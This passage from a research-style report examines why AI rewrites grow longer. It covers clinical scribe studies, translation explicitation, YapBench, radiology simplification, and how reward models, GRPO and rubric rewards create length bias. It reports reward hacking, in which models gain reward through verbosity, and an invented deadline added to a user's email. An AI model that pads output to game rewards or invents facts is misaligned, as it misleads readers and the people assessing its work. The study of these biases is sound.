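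*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Stanford's emergency department, where notes were shorter when doctors used an AI scribe. The study covered 10,344 visits, and doctors used the scribe in 18% of them. Notes averaged 9,442 characters with the scribe and 11,087 without it. But doctors chose when to use it, and did so more often for younger patients, less urgent cases and video consultations. After adjusting for such differences and for each doctor's habits, the researchers estimated that the scribe shortened notes by 690 characters, or about 6% (uncertainty range 273 to 1,107 characters).

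### Why the results for notes conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared the notes with. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20,000 notes from annual check-ups at two hospital systems in Massachusetts, with patients matched by age, sex, race and history of depression.

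| Who wrote the note | Average characters | AI-scribed notes relative to these |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with an AI scribe | 13,629 | |
| Doctor with a human scribe | 16,252 | 0.84 |
| Doctor alone, same period | 7,932 | 1.72 |
| Doctor alone, previous year | 7,489 | 1.82 |

Notes written with the AI scribe were 72% longer or 16% shorter, depending on which row is the baseline. Doctors who adopted the AI scribe may have written long notes anyway, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Notes from the previous year, before the AI scribe was introduced, should include some by doctors who later adopted it, yet they were even shorter. Notes were longest with a human scribe, so the extra length is not unique to language models. Doctors who type everything themselves have a good reason to be brief, and either kind of scribe removes it.

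Templates may explain the Stanford result. Many doctors fill in notes with blocks of standard text, which can make a note very long with almost no typing. Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that doctors relied less on such text when they had a scribe. In a hypothetical example, a scribe produces a 9,000-character note for each of two doctors. One used to type 7,000 characters by hand, so the scribe's note is 1.29 times as long. The other used a template that produced 11,000 characters, so the scribe's note is 0.82 times as long.

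The spread of the Stanford notes supports this explanation. The median note was only slightly shorter with the scribe (8,628 characters, compared with 8,874 without it). The longest quarter of notes started at about 11,900 characters with the scribe and about 13,600 without it. Most of the difference was therefore among the longest notes, where a lot of template text would show up. But the doctors' preference for simpler cases could produce the same pattern, and these figures don't adjust for it.

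In both the Stanford and the Massachusetts data, AI-scribed notes also varied less in length, relative to their average, than notes that doctors wrote alone. This could be because models pull texts towards a typical length, or because a single program replaced the habits of many different doctors.

The kind of visit affects note length more than the scribe does. At Stanford, notes on fairly urgent cases (the second of five levels) were about 4,450 characters longer than notes on cases two levels lower, and notes from the triage area were about 3,500 characters shorter than those from the main beds. Both differences are at least five times the estimated effect of the scribe. A study that pools specialties or settings could find that notes written with scribes are longer or shorter merely because scribes are more common in some of them.

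Some studies compare the AI's draft with the version the doctor files, which keeps the patient and the doctor the same. Their results also conflict. In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), a study of online consultations, the drafts were 4% longer than the final versions, which suggests that clinicians trimmed them. In the emergency department with the 168-word drafts, clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted none, and the final notes had a median of 203 words.

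The two studies measured different text. The first covered only the section on the patient's history, which patients mostly describe aloud, so the scribe hears nearly all of it. The second covered the full note, including conclusions and plans that a doctor may never say in front of the patient, so a short draft may be missing information.

### Emails, prose from bullet points, and descriptions of code

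None of these studies covers the conversions behind the best-known complaints, such as expanding "Sounds good" into a three-paragraph letter. The radiology reports come closest to Daniel's note about the budget meeting, since both were expanded from clipped phrases into full sentences, and their ratios are similar, at 4.8 and 5.6. But Daniel's email is invented, and the radiology prompt required explanations that Marta would not need, so the similarity is weak evidence about real emails.

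The studies of clinical notes show that a fair test of emails would compare the AI's email with the one the same person would have written to the same recipient without help. Dividing the email's length by the length of the note it was based on would count every greeting as expansion, even where any human writer would include one. For bullet points turned into prose, the comparison would be with the paragraph the writer would have produced from the same points.

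The length of a code change is a poor guide to how much explanation it needs. Renaming a function may alter 200 files and need one line of description, while a one-character fix to a security check may need a paragraph. Judged by the ratio of description length to change length, the first description would look concise and the second padded. Here too, the useful comparison is with a competent programmer's description of the same change.

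The table collects the ratios for the conversions with usable counts. The units differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Conversion | Length ratio | Model or tool | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese subtitles into another language and back | 1.33–1.99 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | *HOMURA* |
| English talks into German (human translators: 1.15) | 1.10–1.41 | Eight open models | Javorský and colleagues |
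| Scientific Arabic into Russian, relative to Gemma's translations | 0.66–0.77 | mT5, NLLB, Qwen2.5 | Arabov |
| Radiology reports for patients | 4.4–4.9 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mixtral | Proff and colleagues |
| Dental reports for patients | 1.5 | GPT-4 | Stephan and colleagues |
| Medical research in plain language | 0.73 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Condrey |
| Check-up notes, relative to doctors writing alone | 1.72 | AI scribes | Castro and colleagues |
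| Check-up notes, relative to human scribes | 0.84 | AI scribes | Castro and colleagues |
| Emergency notes, relative to doctors without a scribe | about 0.94 | Microsoft DAX Copilot | Preiksaitis and colleagues |

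## When do added words help, and when are they padding?

Comparing a model's rewrite with a competent person's requires knowing how many words people add. Translation scholars have argued since the 1980s about how much people add and why.

### What human translators add

Blum-Kulka (1986), in *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation*, proposed the explicitation hypothesis. Translators have to interpret a text before translating it, and she suggested that some of their interpretation ends up in the translation. They spell out connections that the original left to the reader, which makes the translation more redundant, even after allowing for differences between the two languages. She expected this from professionals as well as learners.

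Séguinot (1988), in *Pragmatics and the Explicitation Hypothesis*, accepted the central idea but not most of the evidence for it. French translations of English often have more words because French needs prepositions or relative clauses where English strings nouns together. She proposed counting an addition as explicitation only if the translator could have written a correct but less explicit version. In about 20,000 words of business translation from English into French, she found added linking words and clearer connections between sentences, but the vocabulary was generally less precise than in the originals.

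Becher (2011), in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, rejected the hypothesis altogether. He compared English and German business texts with their translations in both directions and found a specific reason for nearly every addition, so he saw no need to assume that translation itself also tends to add words. Some reasons are grammatical, and others concern the reader. A translator might turn "die Alster" into "the lake Alster", for example, because few English readers know that the Alster is a lake in Hamburg. However, Becher did find that translators sometimes keep words they could safely drop, partly to avoid misunderstandings.

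According to Blum-Kulka, any conversion by a human should make a text somewhat more explicit. Becher argues that how much more explicit it becomes depends on the languages and the reader, so some conversions should make the text shorter. Cochrane's plain-language summaries are shorter than the technical reviews, which fits Becher's account better, so no fixed allowance for expansion would suit every conversion.

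Explanations of background knowledge are the easiest additions to count, and they are rare. Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023), in *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, searched about 80,000 pairs of matching Wikipedia sentences, one in English and the other in French, Polish or Spanish. They looked for phrases that explained a name to English readers, such as "the Sambre river" for "la Sambre". Human translators confirmed 227 cases, or about one in 350 pairs. The true rate is probably higher, since the search covered only words near names and the translators did not check every candidate.

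Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *PETra*, collected 3,000 sentence pairs with such explanations from translated talks and European Parliament debates. They note that these additions often make up less than 1% of a text's tokens. Some add no length, such as changing "1 mile" to "1.6 km".

At that rate, background explanations would justify a length ratio of about 1.01. They can explain little of the growth in Bilibili's subtitles, although these counts leave out linking words and pronouns. A patient reading a radiologist's report lacks far more background than a Spanish speaker watching a translated talk, so the justified ratio for a rewrite of the report could be much higher.

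### Good and bad additions in model translations

Models add explanations of the same kind. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) examines extra material in translations by language models for the translation company Language Weaver. One model translated a hospital's "A&E" as the ordinary Italian term for an emergency room, which takes more words but makes sense to Italians. Another turned "Al's was around the corner" into the Italian for "Al's shop was around the corner".

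Other additions had no such justification. A balcony with "a view of the sea" became one with a breathtaking view. The Dutch version of a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea. That would have been ordinary explicitation if the previous sentence had named North Korea, but the sentence alone doesn't identify the country.

Vasileva and Sim tested whether software could find unwarranted additions, using 197 English sentences that models had translated into Italian in 2023. They used professional translators' comments to identify 22 translations with unwarranted additions. Their program flagged every translation with two or more consecutive words that matched nothing in the source. It found 17 of the 22, but also flagged 59 others.

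Only 3 of those 59 were strictly cases of explicitation. Many of the rest were matching errors or normal differences between the languages. In one, the Italian used three words for "get".

Unwarranted additions outnumbered helpful ones 22 to 3, but this is weak evidence about models in general. The researchers did not search the whole sample for helpful additions, and their program could not detect one-word additions. Their clearest examples of good explicitation came from translations made in 2025, so newer models may do better.

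### What a rewrite can and cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on what a rewrite can convey. It measures what one thing reveals about another as a reduction in uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If X has n equally likely values, H(X) is log₂ n bits.

Suppose that Daniel's note is the only thing the model knows about his situation. Whatever he means to tell Marta can then reach the email only through the note, so:

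I(intent; output) ≤ I(intent; note)

This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If Marta considers four meeting times equally likely before Daniel writes, her uncertainty is 2 bits. His "Friday at 10" removes both bits, and no rewrite can remove more.

Suppose Priya is equally likely to deliver her figures on any of five weekdays, so the uncertainty about the day is about 2.3 bits. Daniel didn't mention the day in his note. The model would write "Wednesday evening" whatever Priya had planned, so the sentence removes 0 bits of that uncertainty. Marta will think she knows the day, but she will be wrong four times out of five.

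The same applies to the apology. Daniel may be sorry about the short notice, but if the model adds an apology to every such email, the reader can't tell from it whether he is, so it is only a courtesy.

The limit changes if the model sees more than the note. With access to Priya's messages, it could report a real deadline. The limit also applies only to what the sender means to convey, and a model can add general knowledge that the sender never supplied. Take an invented line from a radiology report:

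> Stable 2 cm hepatic haemangioma.

A model might rewrite it for the patient as follows:

> You have a harmless knot of blood vessels in your liver, about 2 cm across. It hasn't grown since your last scan. These are common and rarely need treatment.

The rewrite has 29 words and the source has 5, a ratio of 5.8, close to the 5.6 for Daniel's email. It adds only general medical knowledge to the report. The extra words are padding for the doctor who ordered the scan, but a patient who has never heard of a haemangioma may need nearly all of them. If the model also added a promise that no further scans were necessary, the report wouldn't support that claim about the patient's care.

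The equivalent for Daniel's email would be an explanation of how budget reviews work. A new employee might find it useful, but Marta would not. Most of what she could still want to know is specific to Daniel, Priya and the draft, so the model can add little to the note that would help her.

To add the right general knowledge, a model has to estimate what the reader already knows. Han and colleagues' translation system does this in a simple way. It explains a name only if it has much closer ties to countries where people speak the source language than to the reader's own. It also skips anything with Wikipedia pages in more than 250 languages, on the assumption that everyone has heard of it. They found that a short phrase was enough to explain an obscure name.

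### Measuring excess against a minimal answer

YapBench is a benchmark that measures how much models write beyond what a user needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 short prompts and paired each with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. If reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer, the researchers rewrote or dropped the prompt. The score for each response is its excess length in characters, ignoring formatting marks:

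excess = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer)

The prompts fall into three categories. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each category, and lower is better. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models.

| Category | Prompts | Example | Minimal answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or empty input | 60 | A row of smileys | Could you clarify your question? | 18 | 190 |
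| Short factual question | 126 | Who wrote *1984*? | George Orwell | 36 | 49.5 |
| One-line coding task | 118 | Count the lines in a file | `wc -l file.txt` | 14 | 21 |
| Overall score | 304 | | | 22.7 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5, which predates today's leading models, had the lowest overall score of the 76 models tested. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation between models. A single model's wordiness could also vary by category. For example, Grok 4 Fast had a median excess of 1.5 characters on coding tasks and 153.5 on factual questions.

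Nobody needs more than "George Orwell", so nearly all the excess on such questions is padding. That makes the measurements easy to interpret but limits what they can show about rewriting. None of the prompts includes a text to rewrite, and Borisov and colleagues left tasks where detail helps, such as drafting a careful message, for a later version. The unclear inputs are most like a very brief note, since they give the model little to work with. But the model should respond to a row of smileys by asking a question, while Daniel's note needs only light editing.

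The method could still be applied to rewriting if researchers wrote a minimal version for a particular reader. For Marta, it might be:

> Hi Marta, I can't make Thursday's budget review because of a supplier visit. Could we do Friday at 10 instead? The draft is attached; section 3 still needs Priya's figures. Daniel

This minimal version has 31 words, so the model's 140-word email has an excess of 109. If the recipient were a new colleague who didn't know Priya, the minimal version would have to explain who she is. That would lower the excess by a few words, even though the model's email never explains this. Like the length ratio, the excess is therefore useful only if you also check the content.

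### Do longer reports help patients?

The best evidence on added explanations comes from radiology reports, because many studies have asked readers for their opinions. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies, in which 387 patients and other laypeople and 121 clinicians evaluated 12,922 simplified reports. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI models.

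In the ten studies where laypeople rated both versions, they rated the simplified reports 2 points higher on a 5-point scale of understandability (uncertainty range 1.54 to 2.46). Clinicians gave the simplified reports an average of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. About 7% of the reports contained an error, such as wrong, missing or invented information. In the two studies that counted clinically significant errors, the rate was 0.9%.

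The simplified reports were often longer because the models added definitions, explanations and analogies as well as using simpler words. Alabed and colleagues think these additions may help patients understand, but could also overload them. The ratings don't show whether the added words helped, since the original reports were both shorter and more technical. A short report in plain words might have scored just as well. The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood the reports, which may differ from how well they would have answered questions about them.

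Patients in related research asked for definitions of technical terms, clear statements about whether a result was normal, and information about what would happen next. A model can supply the definitions from general knowledge, but if the report contains no treatment plan, anything the model adds about next steps is a guess.

*Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) compared two lengths of simplified report at the Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital in London. GPT-4 produced a summary and a full-length simplification of each of 60 CT reports, half from patients with lung cancer and half from patients with colorectal cancer. Three radiologists rated the reports for each cancer. Three patient representatives rated 20 of the reports that the radiologists considered accurate in both versions.

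The patient representatives preferred the full-length versions and rated them slightly more readable and beneficial. The radiologists preferred the summaries for lung cancer and the full-length versions for colorectal cancer. Their written comments, counted by subject in the table, may explain why.

| Radiologists' comments | Lung, summary | Lung, full-length | Colorectal, summary | Colorectal, full-length |
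|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Terms still too technical | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Missing information | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Unnecessary detail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For each cancer, the radiologists preferred the version that drew fewer complaints about incorrect statements. The colorectal summaries also left out more, and one omitted a finding of lymphangitis. The radiologists rarely complained about unnecessary detail at either length. There were so few comments that these differences could be partly chance, but they suggest that the radiologists cared more about errors and omissions than about length.

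The patient representatives' preference is also hard to attribute to length alone. The prompt for the full-length version asked for simple, jargon-free language that a patient with no medical background could understand, while the summary prompt asked for "professional language" that someone could easily explain to a patient. The summaries drew twice as many complaints about technical terms, so the representatives may have preferred the longer reports partly for their plainer wording. All three representatives also had experience of imaging research, so they may have wanted more detail than most patients would.

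Some of the shortest explanations risked misleading patients. One summary called a haemangioma in the liver a "tumour", and a radiologist worried that the patient would think they had a second cancer. Adding "harmless" would have prevented that. In a full-length report, the model called the spread of a bowel cancer "lung cancer spots", which a patient could easily take to mean lung cancer.

Preferences can also differ within a family. One patient representative wrote that at a given moment "I want to read the full report and my husband the summary report".

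### A test for padding

A practical test is to delete the words and ask whether the intended reader loses anything, such as a fact, an explanation, or a courtesy. Ease of reading counts too, because cutting every linking word may keep the facts intact but make the text slow to read.

Invented claims have to be removed first, because the test alone would not catch them. For example, deleting the invented sentence about Wednesday evening would seem to deprive Marta of a useful deadline.

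The test is easy to apply to some other phrases in the email. Daniel's model wrote that he had attached the draft "so that you can look through it beforehand", which is padding because Marta can work out what an attached draft is for. The warning that the total may change is harder to judge without knowing her plans for the draft.

When passages repeat each other, it is safer to delete one at a time and reread what remains. The email to Marta contains two requests for a reply, one about whether she is free on Friday at 10 and a later one about whether the new time suits her. Either could go without loss, but if both go, Marta may not realise that Daniel needs an answer.

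Writers are poor judges of what their readers can infer, because they already know what they meant. They can test an important text by giving the long version to some readers and the short version to others, then asking both groups the same questions. For the radiology report, they might ask whether the spot is dangerous and whether it has grown. If the group with the short version answers as well and as quickly as the other, the deleted words were padding for those readers.

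## How do training rewards favour longer text?

A reward model learns from comparisons in which people, or other models used in their place, chose the better of two answers to the same request. If they choose the longer answer a little too often, training can turn that small preference into much longer text.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to train a reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

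P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons used to train a reward model. A model that used only length would fit the data best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. It would then predict the winner correctly 60% of the time. Information about the content would improve its predictions, but length is much easier to detect than thoroughness. Because longer answers often cover more, the model can learn to use length as a stand-in for thoroughness.

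*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three collections of comparisons between answers. For general questions, people preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. For technical questions, the longer answer got more upvotes from users 59.6% of the time. In the third collection, made up of dialogues, a model wrote one reply meant to be helpful and one meant to be unhelpful. The reply meant to be helpful counted as the better one, and it was longer 63.1% of the time.

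The reward models trained on these collections relied on length more than one would expect from those modest percentages. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical ones and 0.67 for dialogue, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models had low confidence on most pairs throughout training. When their confidence was high, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when it was the wrong choice. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs taught the models to rely on length.

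In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The scores rose strongly with length. This alone doesn't prove a bias, since the longer answers could have been better.

### A reward for length alone

To find out how much length mattered, Singhal and colleagues trained versions of Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with two kinds of reward. One was the usual reward model. The other ignored the content and depended only on how close an answer came to a target length L:

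reward = 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|

They set L to between 120 and 250 tokens, above the model's usual length in each collection. Both kinds of training included a KL penalty. The table compares the results, with win rates measured against the model before reinforcement learning.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, usual reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
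| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, usual reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The researchers also compared the scores of answers whose lengths fell within the same 20-token band. Within these bands, only 2% of the gain in the usual reward remained for general questions, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the maximum length.

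The win rates came from language models imitating human judges, and these models may favour long answers, but the training must also have changed something besides length. When the researchers generated eight answers from the original model and picked the longest, it won only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% on dialogue, although these answers were longer than those from the length-only training. Removing the KL penalty from that training also lowered its win rates, to 53% on general questions and 51% on dialogue. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

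Some of the added text may therefore have been useful. But on general questions, the usual reward produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, and their win rate was only two points higher.

These early experiments used a small model, but later work found similar problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes long-windedness as the most common way models gain reward without doing the task better. Long-windedness also appears with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

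### When the task was to shorten

Reward models can favour longer text even when they are trained to judge summaries, which are meant to be short. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their reward models scored the edited versions higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, however, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

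Models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries than the people who wrote the original posts. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Summaries of news articles, which neither model had trained on, were also longer with human feedback, averaging 175 characters compared with 127 without it.

The instructions to the people who compared summaries may have contributed to the preference for longer text. They listed six qualities roughly in order of importance, with conciseness fifth and style last. In a separate evaluation, people rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on 7-point scales. A summary that left out an important piece of information was supposed to get about 4 for coverage, and one that added anything absent from the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. No scale dealt specifically with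 true but unnecessary details. Raters could lower the overall score for them, but the guidelines were much more explicit about omissions.

Different instructions to raters might reduce the bias. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters to judge how well each summary used its length, so a 200-token summary had to accomplish more than a 100-token one to get the same rating. Under these instructions, length had no significant effect on the ratings, although the researchers also capped the length of every summary.

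### Comparing long and short versions of the same answer

Long and short answers usually differ in more than length. To isolate length, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) compared two rewrites of the same answer. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence English questions from real users. A model then rewrote each answer to be wordier, and rewrote the wordy version to remove the wordiness. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any other changes caused by rewriting would affect both.

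Reward models and commercial models acting as judges preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The researchers made similar pairs for four other features: lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, the correlation with preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, which means people slightly disliked these features on average. These averages don't isolate the effect of length, and people largely shared the models' preference for lists.

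The wordier versions also added content as well as padding. In one example, a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise became 41 words, with advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. A judge could reasonably prefer some of these additions. In their work on YapBench, Borisov and colleagues describe another study, from 2024, which argued that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. But they also cite evidence that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when these were wrong.

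Newer reward models don't always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using concise solutions and versions rewritten to be at least two or three times as long. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was long but only about half the time when it was concise. The four newer models picked the correct solution 75 to 85% of the time when it was concise and 56 to 71% of the time when it was long. These models may have learned to give long solutions lower scores, at least in mathematics, where a short solution can be complete.

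Translation provides a more direct test for rewriting. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rephrase human translations between English and ten other languages, then paired longer and shorter versions of the same passage. They kept only the 1,759 pairs in which two professional bilingual reviewers agreed that both versions were equally good. An unbiased grader would pick the shorter version half the time.

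Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the shorter version only 40.6% of the time for translations out of English and 42.2% for translations into English. Two small open models used as judges picked it about half the time. Three programs trained specifically to grade translations picked it between 50.4% and 60.4% of the time. Training on such scores could therefore make translations longer or shorter, depending on the grader.

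Asking a model to grade conciseness directly may not help much. In a small test, *ConCISE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.11 between a GPT model's conciseness scores and people's ratings, which is indistinguishable from no correlation.

### How a small bias grows

A bias that barely affects individual comparisons can have a large effect on a model trained to get high scores. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that the lengths of a model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the reward rises by *a* points for each extra token and depends on nothing else. The model is trained to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL penalty.

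The best possible result has a known form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β). For an answer of n tokens, this gives:

new probability of n ∝ e^(−(n − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(an ÷ β)

The first factor is the original bell curve, and the second grows with length. Completing the square shows that their product is a bell curve of the same width, with a higher mean:

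new mean = μ + aσ² ÷ β

For example, if σ is 60 tokens, a is 0.002 and β is 0.05, the mean rises by 0.002 × 3,600 ÷ 0.05 = 144 tokens. Answers that originally averaged 200 tokens would then average 344, which is longer than about 99% of the original answers.

The bias behind this change would be hard to notice. Two answers from the original model would differ by about 68 tokens on average, which would add only 0.14 points to the longer answer's reward. The longer answer would then win about 53% of such comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula.

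The values of a and σ are invented, but 0.05 is a realistic value for β. Stiennon and colleagues used it for their main models, and Shen and colleagues did too. The KL penalty would not prevent the calculated shift, which has a KL distance of 144² ÷ (2 × 60²), or about 2.9. Stiennon and colleagues measured distances of 14 and 18 for their two final models.

The formula also suggests that length bias should lengthen rewrites less than open-ended answers. A source text limits what a model can reasonably write, so the lengths of its rewrites may vary less. If σ were 15 tokens instead of 60, the same bias would add only 9 tokens. A model has more freedom when turning a short note into an email than when translating a text closely, so the bias should lengthen the email more.

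Real training doesn't follow the formula closely. Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12, which should have cut the added length to a third. On general questions, the added length fell from 130 tokens to 20, much more than predicted. On technical questions, it fell only from 54 to 47, and on dialogue it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. Training may stop before reaching the best possible result, and an extra token probably doesn't add the same reward at every length. The calculation is therefore better at showing how a small bias can grow than at predicting the length of a particular model's answers.

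### How GRPO can make wrong answers longer

Training can affect length even if the reward model has no length bias. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use with verifiable rewards. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, which a program or another model scores. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

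A positive advantage makes the tokens in an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, divided by the answer's length. The table shows an invented group of four answers, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Effect per token |
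|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is divided by the answer's length, each token in an answer four times as long gets a quarter of the penalty. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Dividing the reward for correct answers in the same way favours short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training on only correct answers would favour shorter outputs, and training on only wrong answers would favour longer ones.

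Researchers disagree about how much this matters. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and interpreted the model's increasingly long answers as a sign that it was learning to check its own work. Samineni and colleagues argue that the answers grew mainly because of how GRPO spreads rewards and penalties over tokens. However, the advantages within a group always add up to zero, so the pressures from good and bad answers partly cancel out. For this reason, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the overall effect in GRPO as small.

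The effect was small in one short training run. In *R²PO* (2026), a model was trained with GRPO for 100 steps and tested on 100 school mathematics problems. Its wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while its correct answers stayed at 212. The effect could accumulate over longer training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that a small Qwen model trained with GRPO gave longer answers when it was wrong. But a model may write more about hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so this difference doesn't by itself show that GRPO caused the extra length.

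A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by length, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. This makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

For rewriting, GRPO treats a below-average score like a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes several versions of Daniel's email and a grader scores them. Per token, GRPO would discourage a bad short version more strongly than a bad long one, but it would also encourage a good short version more strongly than a good long one. Dividing by length therefore gives no clear reason, by itself, to expect longer emails.

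Rewards for correct answers can even make text much shorter. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model explained its reasoning before deciding whether a post broke the rules. When only the final decision earned a reward, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, because the model could shorten them without losing reward.

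### Checklists that reward coverage

Grading a model's output against a rubric, or checklist, can also reward length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared rubrics with a reward for the final answer alone. Responses shrank to almost nothing with the final-answer reward, but grew uncontrollably long with a rubric and no length penalty.

Training rewards may favour longer text because most rubrics are lists of things to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted nearly 13,000 items from rubrics for medical questions. Items that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a safety warning, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

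The researchers used such rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a fairly reliable model graded its responses. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Three leading models, which did not see the rubrics, then used 7-point scales to rate responses from before and after training.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
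| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness improved, but everything else in the table got worse, and conciseness fell the most. The same three models preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's response for 78.4% when they didn't.

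Longer responses tended to satisfy more of the items about what to include, with a correlation of 0.525. Length was not correlated with satisfying the items about what to avoid. Responses grew longer and satisfied more of the inclusion items as training went on, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on a more balanced rubric, which would have better tested whether the imbalance caused responses to grow longer.

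Suppose a rubric for Daniel's email gives one point each for proposing Friday at 10, mentioning the attachment, mentioning Priya's figures, using a polite tone and apologising for the inconvenience. Leaving out the apology loses a fifth of the marks. Adding an unnecessary sentence or inventing a Wednesday deadline loses no marks, because no item covers either. If the model writes without access to the rubric, its safest strategy is to include anything that might earn a point.

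Comparisons between answers don't have such a fixed scoring system, but they may have a similar imbalance. A rater may notice a missing fact more readily than an unnecessary one, especially if the other answer includes the missing fact. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions are consistent with this, but neither they nor Mahmoud and colleagues directly measured how much raters penalise an omission compared with padding of the same size.

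### Do these rewards make rewrites longer?

Most of this research is about answering questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which applies similar ideas to models that process images, notes that the main evidence on length and rewards comes entirely from chat. A few studies involve rewriting or creative writing, and they show that imperfect rewards can favour extra text there too.

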